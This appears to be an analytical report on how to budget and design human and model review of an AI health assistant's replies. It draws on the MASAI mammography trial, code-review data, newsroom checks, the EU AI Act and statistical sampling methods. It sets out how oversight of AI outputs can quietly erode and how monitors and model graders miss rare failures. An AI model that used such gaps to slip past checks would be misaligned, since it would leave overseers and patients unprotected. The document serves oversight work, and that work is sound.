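About 106,000 women took part between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening and the number of readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds results from the next two years. The counts of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

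| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. The researchers did not time the readings, but at the 50 an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, the AI group would have needed about 970 fewer hours.

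The trial mainly tested whether the cheaper procedure, which used AI, would miss more cancers. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the upper limit of 18% narrowly met their target. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference this size could easily be due to chance.

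Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which for the AI group is 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%. Most of the rise in sensitivity came from extra detections, because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of these extra detections were probably dangerous cancers caught early. Others may have been slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed the woman, and treating those does harm without any benefit. Lång and colleagues raised this concern about the extra *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. In the full trial, these accounted for 23 of the 76 extra detections.

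Triage worked because the AI's score concentrated the risk. Lång and colleagues broke down the first 40,000 women in the AI group by score:

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Only 7% of examinations scored 10, but they contained 85% of the cancers radiologists found. The table probably overstates the concentration a little, because it omits cancers that a single reader missed in the low-risk group.

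Lång and colleagues also designed the study to use people's tendency to defer to a machine. They let radiologists see every risk score, expecting high scores to make them more alert and low scores to make them less likely to raise false alarms. False positives did not rise, but the researchers warn that radiologists could come to rely too heavily on the AI.

MASAI tested the triage, the visible scores and the marks together, so it can't show what each contributed. Removing the second reader might have reduced detections while the marks increased them. The trial also ran at a single reading centre, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists.

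*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist plus AI detected about as many cancers as two radiologists, or more, and AI alone was not meaningfully worse. In a Korean study where one radiologist read each mammogram, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The review advises against averaging these trials with MASAI because they were designed to answer different questions.

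### What does not carry over to written answers

In both MASAI and the health assistant's review, experts look for a rare but serious problem among thousands of normal cases. About 0.7% of the women in MASAI's standard group had cancer, and we assume that 0.3% of the assistant's replies are unacceptable. A team might therefore hope to score replies by risk and cut its clinicians' work by 44%.

The biggest obstacle is getting a reliable risk score. MASAI's AI system learned from more than 200,000 examinations, in which about 10,000 cancers were marked and confirmed by biopsy. No comparable collection of dangerous chatbot replies exists, and the model graders tested so far are much worse at this kind of sorting. In the HealthBench experiment with planted errors, they ranked the original reply above the flawed one only about 60% of the time. With a score that weak, sending replies rated low-risk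 to fewer readers would save money mostly by missing more faults.

Radiologists also answer the same question about every image, which is whether the woman needs more tests, but a written reply can fail by giving a wrong dose, omitting a warning, answering the wrong question or reassuring somebody who needs an ambulance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, distinguishes tasks where a system flags findings in images from open-ended reasoning, where a clinician has to combine unstructured information. It finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, which are both image tasks.

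The Swedish researchers could find the cancers that radiologists missed because those cancers usually grow until someone diagnoses them, and a national registry records the diagnosis. A patient who damages their liver after bad advice from an AI assistant may never tell its owners, and the hospital may not know that the assistant was involved. Without similar follow-up, a team that halved its reviews might never learn of any resulting harm, even though it would see the savings immediately.

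Finally, MASAI removed only a second reader, so a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. If one clinician currently checks each of the assistant's replies, the equivalent cut would leave most replies with no human reader, which is a much bigger step than the trial tested.

### Queues and sign-off in code review

Software companies are an early example of what happens when AI produces work faster than people can check it. A developer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it before it is merged into the shared code. The software that manages this pre-release review records who approved what and when.

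*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company had almost reached that goal by April 2026, when it labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers were covering more pull requests than people were, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comments. Someone checking only the sign-offs would have thought the system was working normally, since people were still approving changes.

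It is unclear whether this did any damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the share that needed fixes. Perhaps the comments had never prevented many faults, or the automated reviewers caught them instead. But because the volume of changes doubled, a flat rate still means about twice as many reversals. Developers also reverse a change only when somebody notices a problem, so the measure would miss a security hole that nobody has found yet. Unlike faulty code, which often fails visibly, bad medical advice may leave no trace in the service's own data.

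Formal review has also declined among some contributors to open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and counted how many had a formal review by a person other than the author. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Pull requests with signs of AI authorship were also reviewed less often than others, by a median of 8 percentage points. That gap vanished when the figures were weighted by contributor, so it may be due more to which contributors use AI than to how reviewers treat AI-written code.

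Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Developers who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the volume than those who did not. This is only a correlation, since developers with the longest review queues may have been the most eager to try AI. The strategies developers rated most helpful included giving review more time and resources, and having developers fix problems in their own code before they ask a colleague to review it.

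The survey also suggests that people's role in review is changing. About 71% of respondents said they now focused more on high-level matters such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. More than half said they spent more effort checking that a change solved the right problem. These are self-reports, and only about 9% of the people invited took part.

Organisations have drawn opposite conclusions about human review. According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from Debian, an open-source operating system, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require a person to review every change. The company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that people must not review code.

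A queue can weaken review without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose five clinicians each spend eight hours a day on ten-minute reviews of a health assistant's replies. They can check 240 replies a day. If 300 arrive, the backlog grows by 60 every day, and within a week patients are waiting more than a day for an answer. The clinicians can clear all 300 by cutting each review to eight minutes. Every reply would still have a clinician's approval, and only the hidden checks described earlier would show whether they were missing more errors.

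### Who checks, and when they can stop

Checking is much faster for someone who already knows the answer. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, asked Norwegian news organisations how long their human checks take. At the newspaper *Bergens Tidende*, AI writes a short version of each finished story, and the reporter who wrote the story checks it. An editor there estimated that the check takes between a few seconds and two minutes, while writing the short version without AI takes three to five minutes. About one in ten of the AI versions needs a fix.

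If the reporter's check takes one minute and writing by hand takes four, these estimates give 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 minutes under GDPval's formula, a gain of nearly threefold. An editor's second check adds a minute or two, which reduces the gain to about 1.4-fold if the editor would not have checked a handwritten version.

Nobody measured how long the checking took. Trattner discloses that the newspaper and its owner help fund his research centre. The newspaper says that, as far as it knows, it has never published a critical mistake in one of these summaries, but a summary is unusually easy for a reporter to check right after writing the story.

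Another Norwegian paper, *VG*, adds a cheaper check before human review. One model suggests headlines and search terms for about 200 articles a day, and a second model screens the suggestions before a journalist sees them. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. This spares journalists some obviously poor suggestions, but the rejection rate doesn't measure how many bad ones the second model let through.

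For the health assistant, the equivalent of the reporter is the patient's own doctor, who already knows about the liver disease. A clinician on a central team has to look it up or guess. Sending replies to the patient's doctor could therefore make reviews quicker and better, if that doctor has the time.

Most reviewers don't know the correct answer in advance, which makes their work slow. The cognitive engineer Karen Feigh explains why in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), republished by the Kansas Press Association. Writers usually know when they have finished, but a checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it would take, and so has no obvious point at which to stop. The clinician who reads the paracetamol reply can check the dose, the sachet's ingredients and possible interactions, and still wonder whether something else is wrong.

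When a reviewer finds an error, somebody has to correct it and check the correction. If there is no error, the reviewer has nothing to show for the effort. Feigh compares the task to airport security, where screeners miss rare threats more often than common ones because they come to expect to find nothing. AI writing makes errors even easier to miss, because fluent text seems more credible and an AI system sounds just as confident when it is wrong.

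Checking can take little work when it has a definite stopping point, as in formal mathematics. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program checks every step. If the program accepts the proof, people know that the conclusion follows without having to read what may be hundreds of pages. They only need to check that the formal statement matches what they meant and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own.

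Checking that a Lean statement matches the intended theorem still matters. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Suppose somebody writes it in Lean for "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, and forgets to require that they be positive. The resulting statement is false because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would correctly accept a one-line disproof of that statement, but this would not disprove Fermat's theorem. A mathematician can spot the mistake by reading a single line, though such mistakes are harder to spot when a statement depends on long chains of definitions.

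No program can certify that medical advice is good, but software can do parts of the check. It could add up the paracetamol that a reply allows in 24 hours and compare the total with 4,000 mg. The clinician would then check only whether 4,000 mg is the right limit for this patient. A form with a fixed set of questions, like the one in VERA-MH, also lets reviewers know when they are finished, but it misses faults that the questions don't cover.

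### What the EU AI Act requires of human overseers

Some organisations will have to provide human oversight whether or not it saves money. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers high-risk AI systems. It requires their providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

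- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system safely.

Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article generally requires a person to approve every output, and neither sets a minimum review time or limits how many errors a reviewer may miss.

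The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have *separately* verified and confirmed it. (EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.) MASAI's second radiologists would not have met that standard, because they could see the first radiologist's assessment.

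Separate checks help most when people make different mistakes. If each of two officers wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 1%. If the same blurred image or the same high-confidence software result misleads them both, the figure could be close to 10%.

EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone these duties in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. For high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, including biometric identification, the start date moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, it moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

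The later date would apply to the health assistant if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. Its owners could not safely rely on a clinician's signature under every reply. If she had only thirty seconds for each one, she would have no real chance to find out when to use her authority to override the assistant.

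## How to budget review when errors are costly

Most reviews of the health assistant's replies find no problem. The budget below keeps the running example's assumptions that each review takes ten minutes and costs $20, and that 0.3% of replies are unacceptable. It also assumes that a clinician catches 70% of unacceptable replies and wrongly rejects 2% of acceptable ones.

### When a check pays for itself

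Pre-release review is worth its cost when

probability that a reply is unacceptable × chance of catching it × harm if it gets through > cost of the review

Here, review is worthwhile if 0.003 × 0.70 × harm > $20, so the harm must exceed about $9,500. Clinicians read about 476 replies for each harmful reply they stop. If each review cost $86, as one GDPval grading did, the threshold would be about $41,000.

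The harm figure is an average over everyone who gets an unacceptable reply, including patients who ignore it. If one in 50 of the people who get such a reply suffers an injury valued at $500,000, the average is $10,000 and the check just covers its cost. The figure has to include what patients lose, because a company that counted only its likely legal bills would check too little.

A second clinician who reviews what the first accepted has fewer faults left to find. If the two make mistakes independently, the second review is worth its $20 cost when 0.003 × 0.30 × 0.70 × harm > $20, or when harm exceeds about $31,700.

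An average failure rate can lead a team to spend its review budget on the wrong replies. Suppose one reply in ten concerns a dose or a possible emergency, and 2.1% of these high-risk replies are unacceptable, compared with 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate would be only 0.3%.

| Replies | Unacceptable | One clinician pays above | An independent second pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 0.3% | $9,500 | $31,700 |
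| High-risk (10%) | 2.1% | $1,400 | $4,500 |
| The rest (90%) | 0.1% | $28,600 | $95,200 |

If the average harm is $10,000, the first row suggests checking every reply once. The other two rows suggest checking the high-risk replies twice and the rest not at all. MASAI applied the same principle by keeping the second radiologist only for the examinations with the highest risk scores.

### False alarms and shared blind spots

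Of 10,000 replies, 30 are unacceptable. A clinician catches 21 of them but also rejects about 199 acceptable replies, so nine rejections in ten are false alarms. If each false alarm costs $20 to resolve, they add only 40 cents to the average cost of a review and raise the first threshold to about $9,700. False alarms matter more when clinicians reject acceptable replies more often or when delay is expensive. If clinicians reject 10% of acceptable replies and each false alarm costs $100, the threshold rises to about $14,300.

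Shared mistakes weaken the case for a second reviewer even more. Suppose 15% of unacceptable replies contain a fault that no clinician on the panel would recognise, such as the old advice about peanuts. Each clinician still catches 70% of all unacceptable replies, which is 82% of those with faults the panel can recognise. Two clinicians together now catch 82% of all unacceptable replies, compared with 91% if their mistakes were independent. The second review is worth its cost only when a missed unacceptable reply costs more than about $54,000.

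A team can look for a shared blind spot by giving two clinicians the same 100 planted unacceptable replies. Both should miss the same nine or so if their errors are independent, and the same 18 or so if they share the blind spot. The test can't cover faults that nobody in the organisation knows about, because whoever plants a fault must recognise it as one. When errors overlap, a different kind of check may be a better use of $20 than another similar clinician. For example, a pharmacist might notice other problems, and software can add up doses.

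### How many clean replies show that failures are rare

If a team reviews a random sample of 300 replies and finds none unacceptable, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate of unacceptable replies is below about 1%, because at a 1% rate a sample that size would contain none only about 5% of the time. The exact upper limit for *n* observations, given in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Drug-safety staff use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

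The rule assumes that graders notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If clinicians catch 70% of failures, the corrected limit is the original limit divided by 0.7.

| Clean replies | Cost | Upper limit if graders miss nothing | Upper limit if they catch 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $6,000 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
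| 1,000 | $20,000 | 0.3% | 0.43% |
| 3,000 | $60,000 | 0.1% | 0.14% |

To lower the limit to 0.1% with clinicians who catch 70%, the team would need about 4,300 clean replies, at a cost of $86,000.

"Clean" has to mean that no failures remain after a second review, because clinicians with a 2% false alarm rate would reject about six of 300 good replies.

An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.01%, ten times better than a 0.1% target, would still fail this test 26% of the time by producing at least one failure in 3,000 replies. One failure raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.16%. The team should decide in advance how it will respond to a failure, because drawing new samples until one has no failures would make the 95% confidence level meaningless.

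### Sampling where the failures are

A random sample of 400 replies would contain about 1.2 unacceptable ones. If the team took all 400 from the high-risk group, it would expect about 8.4. Sampling only that group is a good way to find faults to fix, but it gives no estimate for the other 90% of replies.

Stratified sampling divides the replies into groups, samples each one, and weights the results by the groups' shares of traffic. Suppose 10% of the assistant's replies last month were high-risk, and clinicians graded 200 high-risk replies and 200 others. They found four unacceptable replies, all high-risk. The raw rate is 4 / 400 = 1%, which is far too high because high-risk replies make up half the sample but only 10% of traffic. The weighted estimate is 0.1 × (4 / 200) + 0.9 × (0 / 200) = 0.2%.

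Each high-risk reply in this sample represents five replies, and each lower-risk reply represents 45. Finding one unacceptable lower-risk reply would therefore raise the estimate from 0.2% to 0.65%. The team should review enough lower-risk replies to keep such jumps small. Under the assumed failure rates, the most precise split is about 134 high-risk and 266 lower-risk replies, which makes 400 reviews as informative as about 650 random ones. Sampling the groups in proportion to their size would be barely more precise than random sampling.

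A team can go further and give each reply its own chance of selection, based on a risk score. Each selected reply is then weighted by one divided by that chance. The weights keep the estimate unbiased even when the scores are bad, as long as every reply had some chance of selection, but bad scores make the estimate erratic. Suppose a reply contains a dangerous dose, but a model grader gives it a very low risk score, so it has a one in 1,000 chance of review. If a clinician reviews it and finds the error, it counts as 1,000 unacceptable replies, and the estimated failure rate for the month jumps by ten percentage points. The other 999 times in 1,000, the reply goes unreviewed and adds nothing to the estimated failure rate.

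Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) show this happening with real data in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*. They estimated approval of a politician's messaging from a survey, using a model to choose whose answers to collect. When the model had little training data, choosing the people for whom its predictions were most uncertain gave worse estimates than choosing at random. To fix this, they mix the two methods, relying more on random choice when the model's uncertainty is a poor guide to its errors. In their tests, the mixture was essentially never worse than either method alone. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) similarly concentrates sampling on the kinds of input where failures cluster, but mixes in ordinary sampling to limit the weights. If every reply from the health assistant has at least a 1% chance of review, no weight can exceed 100.

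The benefit of risk scores varies widely. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) at Amazon combined groups with risk scores and tested the method on six datasets in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. For a system that misread about 1% of handwritten digits, 100 labels gave an estimate with about one ninth the squared error of random sampling. On breast cancer data, risk scores alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding groups produced a 1.65-fold gain. On another set of digits, adding groups reduced the gain from 3.4-fold to 2.2-fold. All these systems chose from a fixed list of answers and gave a score for each, which probably makes their errors easier to predict than those in written medical advice.

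### More replies or more graders

With money for 200 reviews, a team could have clinicians grade 200 replies once or 100 replies twice. Suppose it wants the assistant's average score. The uncertainty has three parts:

Variance of the average = (real differences) / *N* + (noise) / (*N* × *K*) + (severity) / *G*

*N* is the number of replies, *K* the number of grades per reply, and *G* the number of clinicians who share the work equally. The variances invented earlier for the 10-point scale were 4 for real differences, 3 for pattern and occasion noise together, and 1 for severity.

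| Design | Standard error with 2 clinicians | Standard error with 10 clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| 200 replies, one grade each | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| 100 replies, two grades each | 0.74 | 0.39 |

Grading more replies helps slightly, but using more clinicians helps far more. If two clinicians graded thousands of replies, the average would still depend on how strict those two are. When the same clinicians grade two assistants, their strictness cancels out of the comparison, but any preference they have for one assistant's style does not. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point about model graders that favour particular systems. Only adding graders reduces that error, no matter how many replies each one grades.

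Studies seem to disagree about whether to spend a fixed review budget on more items or on more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a study of machine translation, found that system rankings were more stable when graders rated *n* documents once than when they rated half as many twice. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can make results more reproducible on the same budget.

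How a team should divide its budget between items and raters depends largely on what it wants to measure. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used people's ratings of things like toxic comments and chatbot safety to simulate comparisons between two models, with budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings and up to 500 raters per item. Two of the researchers, Korn and Welty (2026), summarise the results in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a post for Google. They recommend more items for testing whether a model matches the majority's verdict, and more raters, often over ten per item, for capturing the range of opinion. About 1,000 ratings could be enough if the team chose the right balance of items and raters.

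For the health assistant, the range of clinicians' opinions about a double dose of paracetamol matters less than whether the reply is dangerous. That favours grading more replies, with enough of them graded by two people to measure agreement. The 1,000 figure is also too optimistic for a small panel, because the simulations treated ratings of different items as independent, although the same people usually rate many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this using toxic comments that people had rated in batches of 20. The number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. Even that was for an easy case, in which the researchers had randomly altered 30% of the worse model's responses.

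### When to buy a second grade

The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much more reliable a reply's score becomes with a second grade, but most replies don't need the extra reliability. A team can save money by buying second grades only where they might change a decision.

In sample review, every rejection is worth checking again. Clinicians would reject about 2.2% of replies when only 0.3% are unacceptable, so the uncorrected failure rate would be about seven times the true rate. Checking the 220 rejections again costs $4,400, while regrading all 10,000 replies costs $200,000.

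In pre-release review, a second opinion on rejections can be dangerous. Suppose a second clinician reads the 220 rejected replies without seeing the first clinician's reasons, and the team releases any that the second accepts. This clears about 195 false alarms. But the second clinician also misses 30% of the 21 dangerous replies, so about six go to patients after the first clinician had caught them. It is safer to show the second clinician the objection and release the reply only if the objection is wrong. If writing a new reply takes no longer than a second review, the team can rewrite rejected replies instead.

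Second grades on accepted replies look for faults that the first clinician missed. Nine of these remain among the 10,000 replies. Suppose that the first clinician graded 1,500 replies as weak, including six of those nine:

| Which accepted replies get a second grade | Cost | Further faults caught | Cost per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 9,780 | $195,600 | 6.3 | $31,000 |
| The 1,500 graded weak | $30,000 | 4.2 | $7,100 |
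| The 8,280 graded strong | $165,600 | 2.1 | $79,000 |

If the average harm is $10,000, a second grade is worth its cost only for replies first graded "weak". This result depends on a guess that most missed faults are in those replies. The guess may be wrong, because more than a quarter of the VERA-MH clinicians' disagreements were between the best rating and the worst. The team should test it by regrading a random sample of replies graded "strong".

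*Minority Reports* (2025) treats the number of repeat grades as a choice for each task, informed by a forecast of which assignments will turn out badly. Such a forecast would be valuable when errors are costly, but attempts to predict which HealthBench cases physicians would dispute did little better than guessing.

### Prediction-powered inference

A model grader can score every reply for a few dollars, but its average may be wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a way to use the cheap scores and correct their bias with a small random set of expert scores:

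Estimate = (model's average on all replies) − (average of model score minus expert score on the replies experts graded)

Suppose the team wants to know what share of replies are strong. The model grader rates 77% of 10,000 replies as strong. Clinicians grade a random 124 of them and disagree with the model on eight. The model rated seven of these as strong when the clinicians didn't, and the clinicians rated the other one as strong when the model didn't. The model therefore overestimates the share by (7 − 1) / 124, or about 5 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 72%.

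The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(σ²_difference / *n* + σ²_model / *N*)

where *n* is the number of expert grades and *N* the number of model grades. When *N* is very large, only the first term matters. In this example the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 0.45 and the differences have one of 0.25. Without the model, 400 expert grades would give a variance of 0.45² / 400. With it, the team gets the same precision from 400 × 0.25² / 0.45², or about 124 expert grades. The saving is 276 reviews, worth $5,520.

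The clinicians must grade a random selection, or one with known weights. The team also can't use the same 124 replies to improve the model grader's instructions. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the model's errors would then look smaller than they are and the interval would be too narrow.

The example is a favorable case because the model disagrees with clinicians on only 6.5% of replies. HealthBench's physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases. If the model disagreed with clinicians that often, the differences between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.47, larger than the 0.45 of the experts' own scores. The corrected estimate would then be worse than one that ignored the model. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting the weight given to the model's scores, reducing it to zero if they are useless.

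Even a very large number of model grades can't replace all the expert ones. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows that a study that would need *n*\* expert grades without any model grades still needs at least *n*\*(1 − ρ²) with them, where ρ is the correlation between model and expert grades. With *n*\* = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, the minimum is 60. The study would need 65 expert grades if it had 2,000 model grades, and just under 100 if it had 400.

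Noise in the experts' grades also limits how much a model grader can reduce the number of expert grades needed. If one clinician's reliability is 0.36, roughly HealthBench's level, even a model grader that made no errors would correlate with that clinician at only 0.6, and the team would still need 256 of its 400 expert grades. Calibrating the clinicians therefore also makes the model grader more useful.

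Kim also calculates how much a team saves by sending experts more of the items the model handles poorly. The saving was up to 12.9% when the model was very good on one kind of item and poor on the other (ρ² of 0.8 and 0.1), but barely 2% when the gap was smaller (0.6 and 0.3). For most teams, this probably doesn't justify much extra complexity.

The best share of replies to send to experts depends on cost. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive it for random selection:

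Share = √[(model's cost / expert's cost) × *E* / (variance of expert scores − *E*)]

*E* is the average squared difference between the model's score and the expert's. In the example, if a model grade costs one cent, experts would grade about 1.5% of replies, or one in 65. A $2,500 budget would then buy about 7,900 model grades and 121 expert grades.

In the main test, which compared two chatbots, the method reached a set precision with about 40% of the usual budget. But the "expert" was a larger model, and the cheap grader had learned to predict that model's choices. The method still helped on a question-answering test with human labels. In that test, using the model's uncertainty to choose which answers to send to people was little better than choosing at random, because the uncertainty estimates were poor.

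None of this works well for rare failures. A random sample of 124 replies would contain no unacceptable reply 69% of the time. If the model grader also passed everything, the formula would give a failure rate of zero with an interval of zero width. For dangerous replies, the team has to fall back on the rule of three, which needs thousands of reviews.

### Letting the model's confidence decide

Some teams let a model grader decide the cases where its confidence is high and send the rest to another reviewer. In recent tests, that reviewer is usually a stronger model, which is cheaper to study than human review. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a small, fast grader that sent its uncertain cases to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone on 1,610 pairs of answers, at 41% of the price. It did less well on pairs designed to mislead through style,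 and on prose with no reference answer. Free-text medical advice has no reference answer, and in the paracetamol example the dangerous reply was as fluent as the strong one.

The confidence threshold for passing a case on can also be hard to set. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) set this threshold on one set of examples and tested it on another. On one benchmark, the method came within a point of the stronger model, but only by sending it 80% of the cases. On another, it sent 16% and fell 17 points short, because the 78 examples used to set the threshold happened to be easier than the rest. More generally, *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that model graders' confidence significantly overstated how often they were right.

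*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes a grader that searches the web when its confidence is low, and flags the case for a person if its confidence stays low. The method puts a statistical limit on the grader's error rate. This offers little protection when failures are rare, because a grader that passed every reply would meet a limit of 1%. A team that wants protection needs a limit on the share of *unacceptable* replies that the grader passes.

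A model's overconfidence does more harm when a team uses confidence to decide which replies a clinician checks than when it uses confidence to sample replies for estimating a failure rate. Sampling weights correct for badly chosen replies on average, but a confident mistake that skips the clinician's check goes uncorrected, and the patient gets the wrong dose. The team should therefore choose replies for checking by something it can verify, such as whether they mention a dose, and have clinicians read a random sample of the replies the model passes.

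### A monthly budget

Suppose the assistant sends 10,000 replies a month, 1,000 of them high-risk, and the average harm from an unacceptable reply is $10,000. By the break-even rule, two clinicians should check each high-risk reply. That holds even if they share the blind spot described above, which raises the threshold for adding a second clinician to these replies from $4,500 to $7,700, still below the $10,000 average harm. The other 9,000 replies get sample review only.

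| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First check of high-risk replies | 1,000 | $20,000 |
| Second check of those the first clinician accepts | 966 | $19,320 |
| Random sample of other replies | 300 | $6,000 |
| Double grading within that sample | 50 | $1,000 |
| Adjudicating and rewriting rejected replies | 65, at 20 minutes each | $2,600 |
| Drift checks | 122 hidden replies and 50 old ones regraded | $3,440 |
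| Calibration | One month's share of the yearly cost | $2,350 |
| Reserve | 15% | $8,200 |
| Total | | about $63,000 |

The calibration line spreads three costs over the year: $9,000 for the pool of graded examples, $1,200 for each of eight clinicians to practise and qualify, and $200 for each of four recalibrations a month after clinicians' time away. The work needs about six clinicians at 400 reviews a month, and the other two cover absences. The reserve pays for unexpected work, such as responding to a changed guideline or a complaint that makes the team recheck old replies.

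| Plan | Monthly cost | Unacceptable replies that reach patients |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | 30 |
| One clinician checks every reply | $200,000 | 9 |
| The budget above | $63,000 | 11 (13 with shared blind spots) |

The budget gives nearly the same protection as checking everything once, at less than a third of the cost. Almost all of that saving comes from knowing where the failures are. If the team is wrong about the 9,000 "safer" replies and 0.5% of them are unacceptable, 45 bad replies a month would go out unchecked. The monthly sample of 300 would have a 65% chance of catching at least one in the first month and a 96% chance within three months.

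The team can also use the hidden replies to test the other large assumption, that clinicians catch 70% of unacceptable replies. About 61 of the hidden replies each month are unacceptable, so after three months the team would know the actual catch rate to within about seven percentage points and could use that instead. The 300 sampled replies can also serve as the expert grades for prediction-powered inference, at no extra cost.

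### Harms that should not have a price

Many people would object to a formula that weighs injury to a patient's liver against the cost of a clinician's time. Their case is strongest when, as here, the organisation saves the money while the patients bear the injury and never agreed to the trade-off. They might prefer a fixed standard, such as stopping at least 90% of unacceptable high-risk replies, whatever the cost.

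A fixed standard is reasonable, but the service needs enough clinician time to meet it. One clinician stops 70% of errors and two independent ones stop 91%, so meeting the standard takes two, or about 330 hours of reading a month in total. If the service has only 200 hours, clinicians will have to skip replies or hurry, and the service will miss its standard while appearing to meet it. If the clinicians all miss the same 15% of errors, adding more of them can't raise the share stopped above 85%. The team would then have to retrain them, add a different kind of check, or stop the assistant from answering the questions where they miss errors.

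Time clinicians spend reading chatbot replies is also time away from patients, so a service that refuses to compare costs may cause harm elsewhere without noticing. A standard of 90% is also a decision about how much protection is enough. A third clinician would stop about one more dangerous reply a month, for about $19,000. A service that uses only two has decided not to pay that, and should say so openly.
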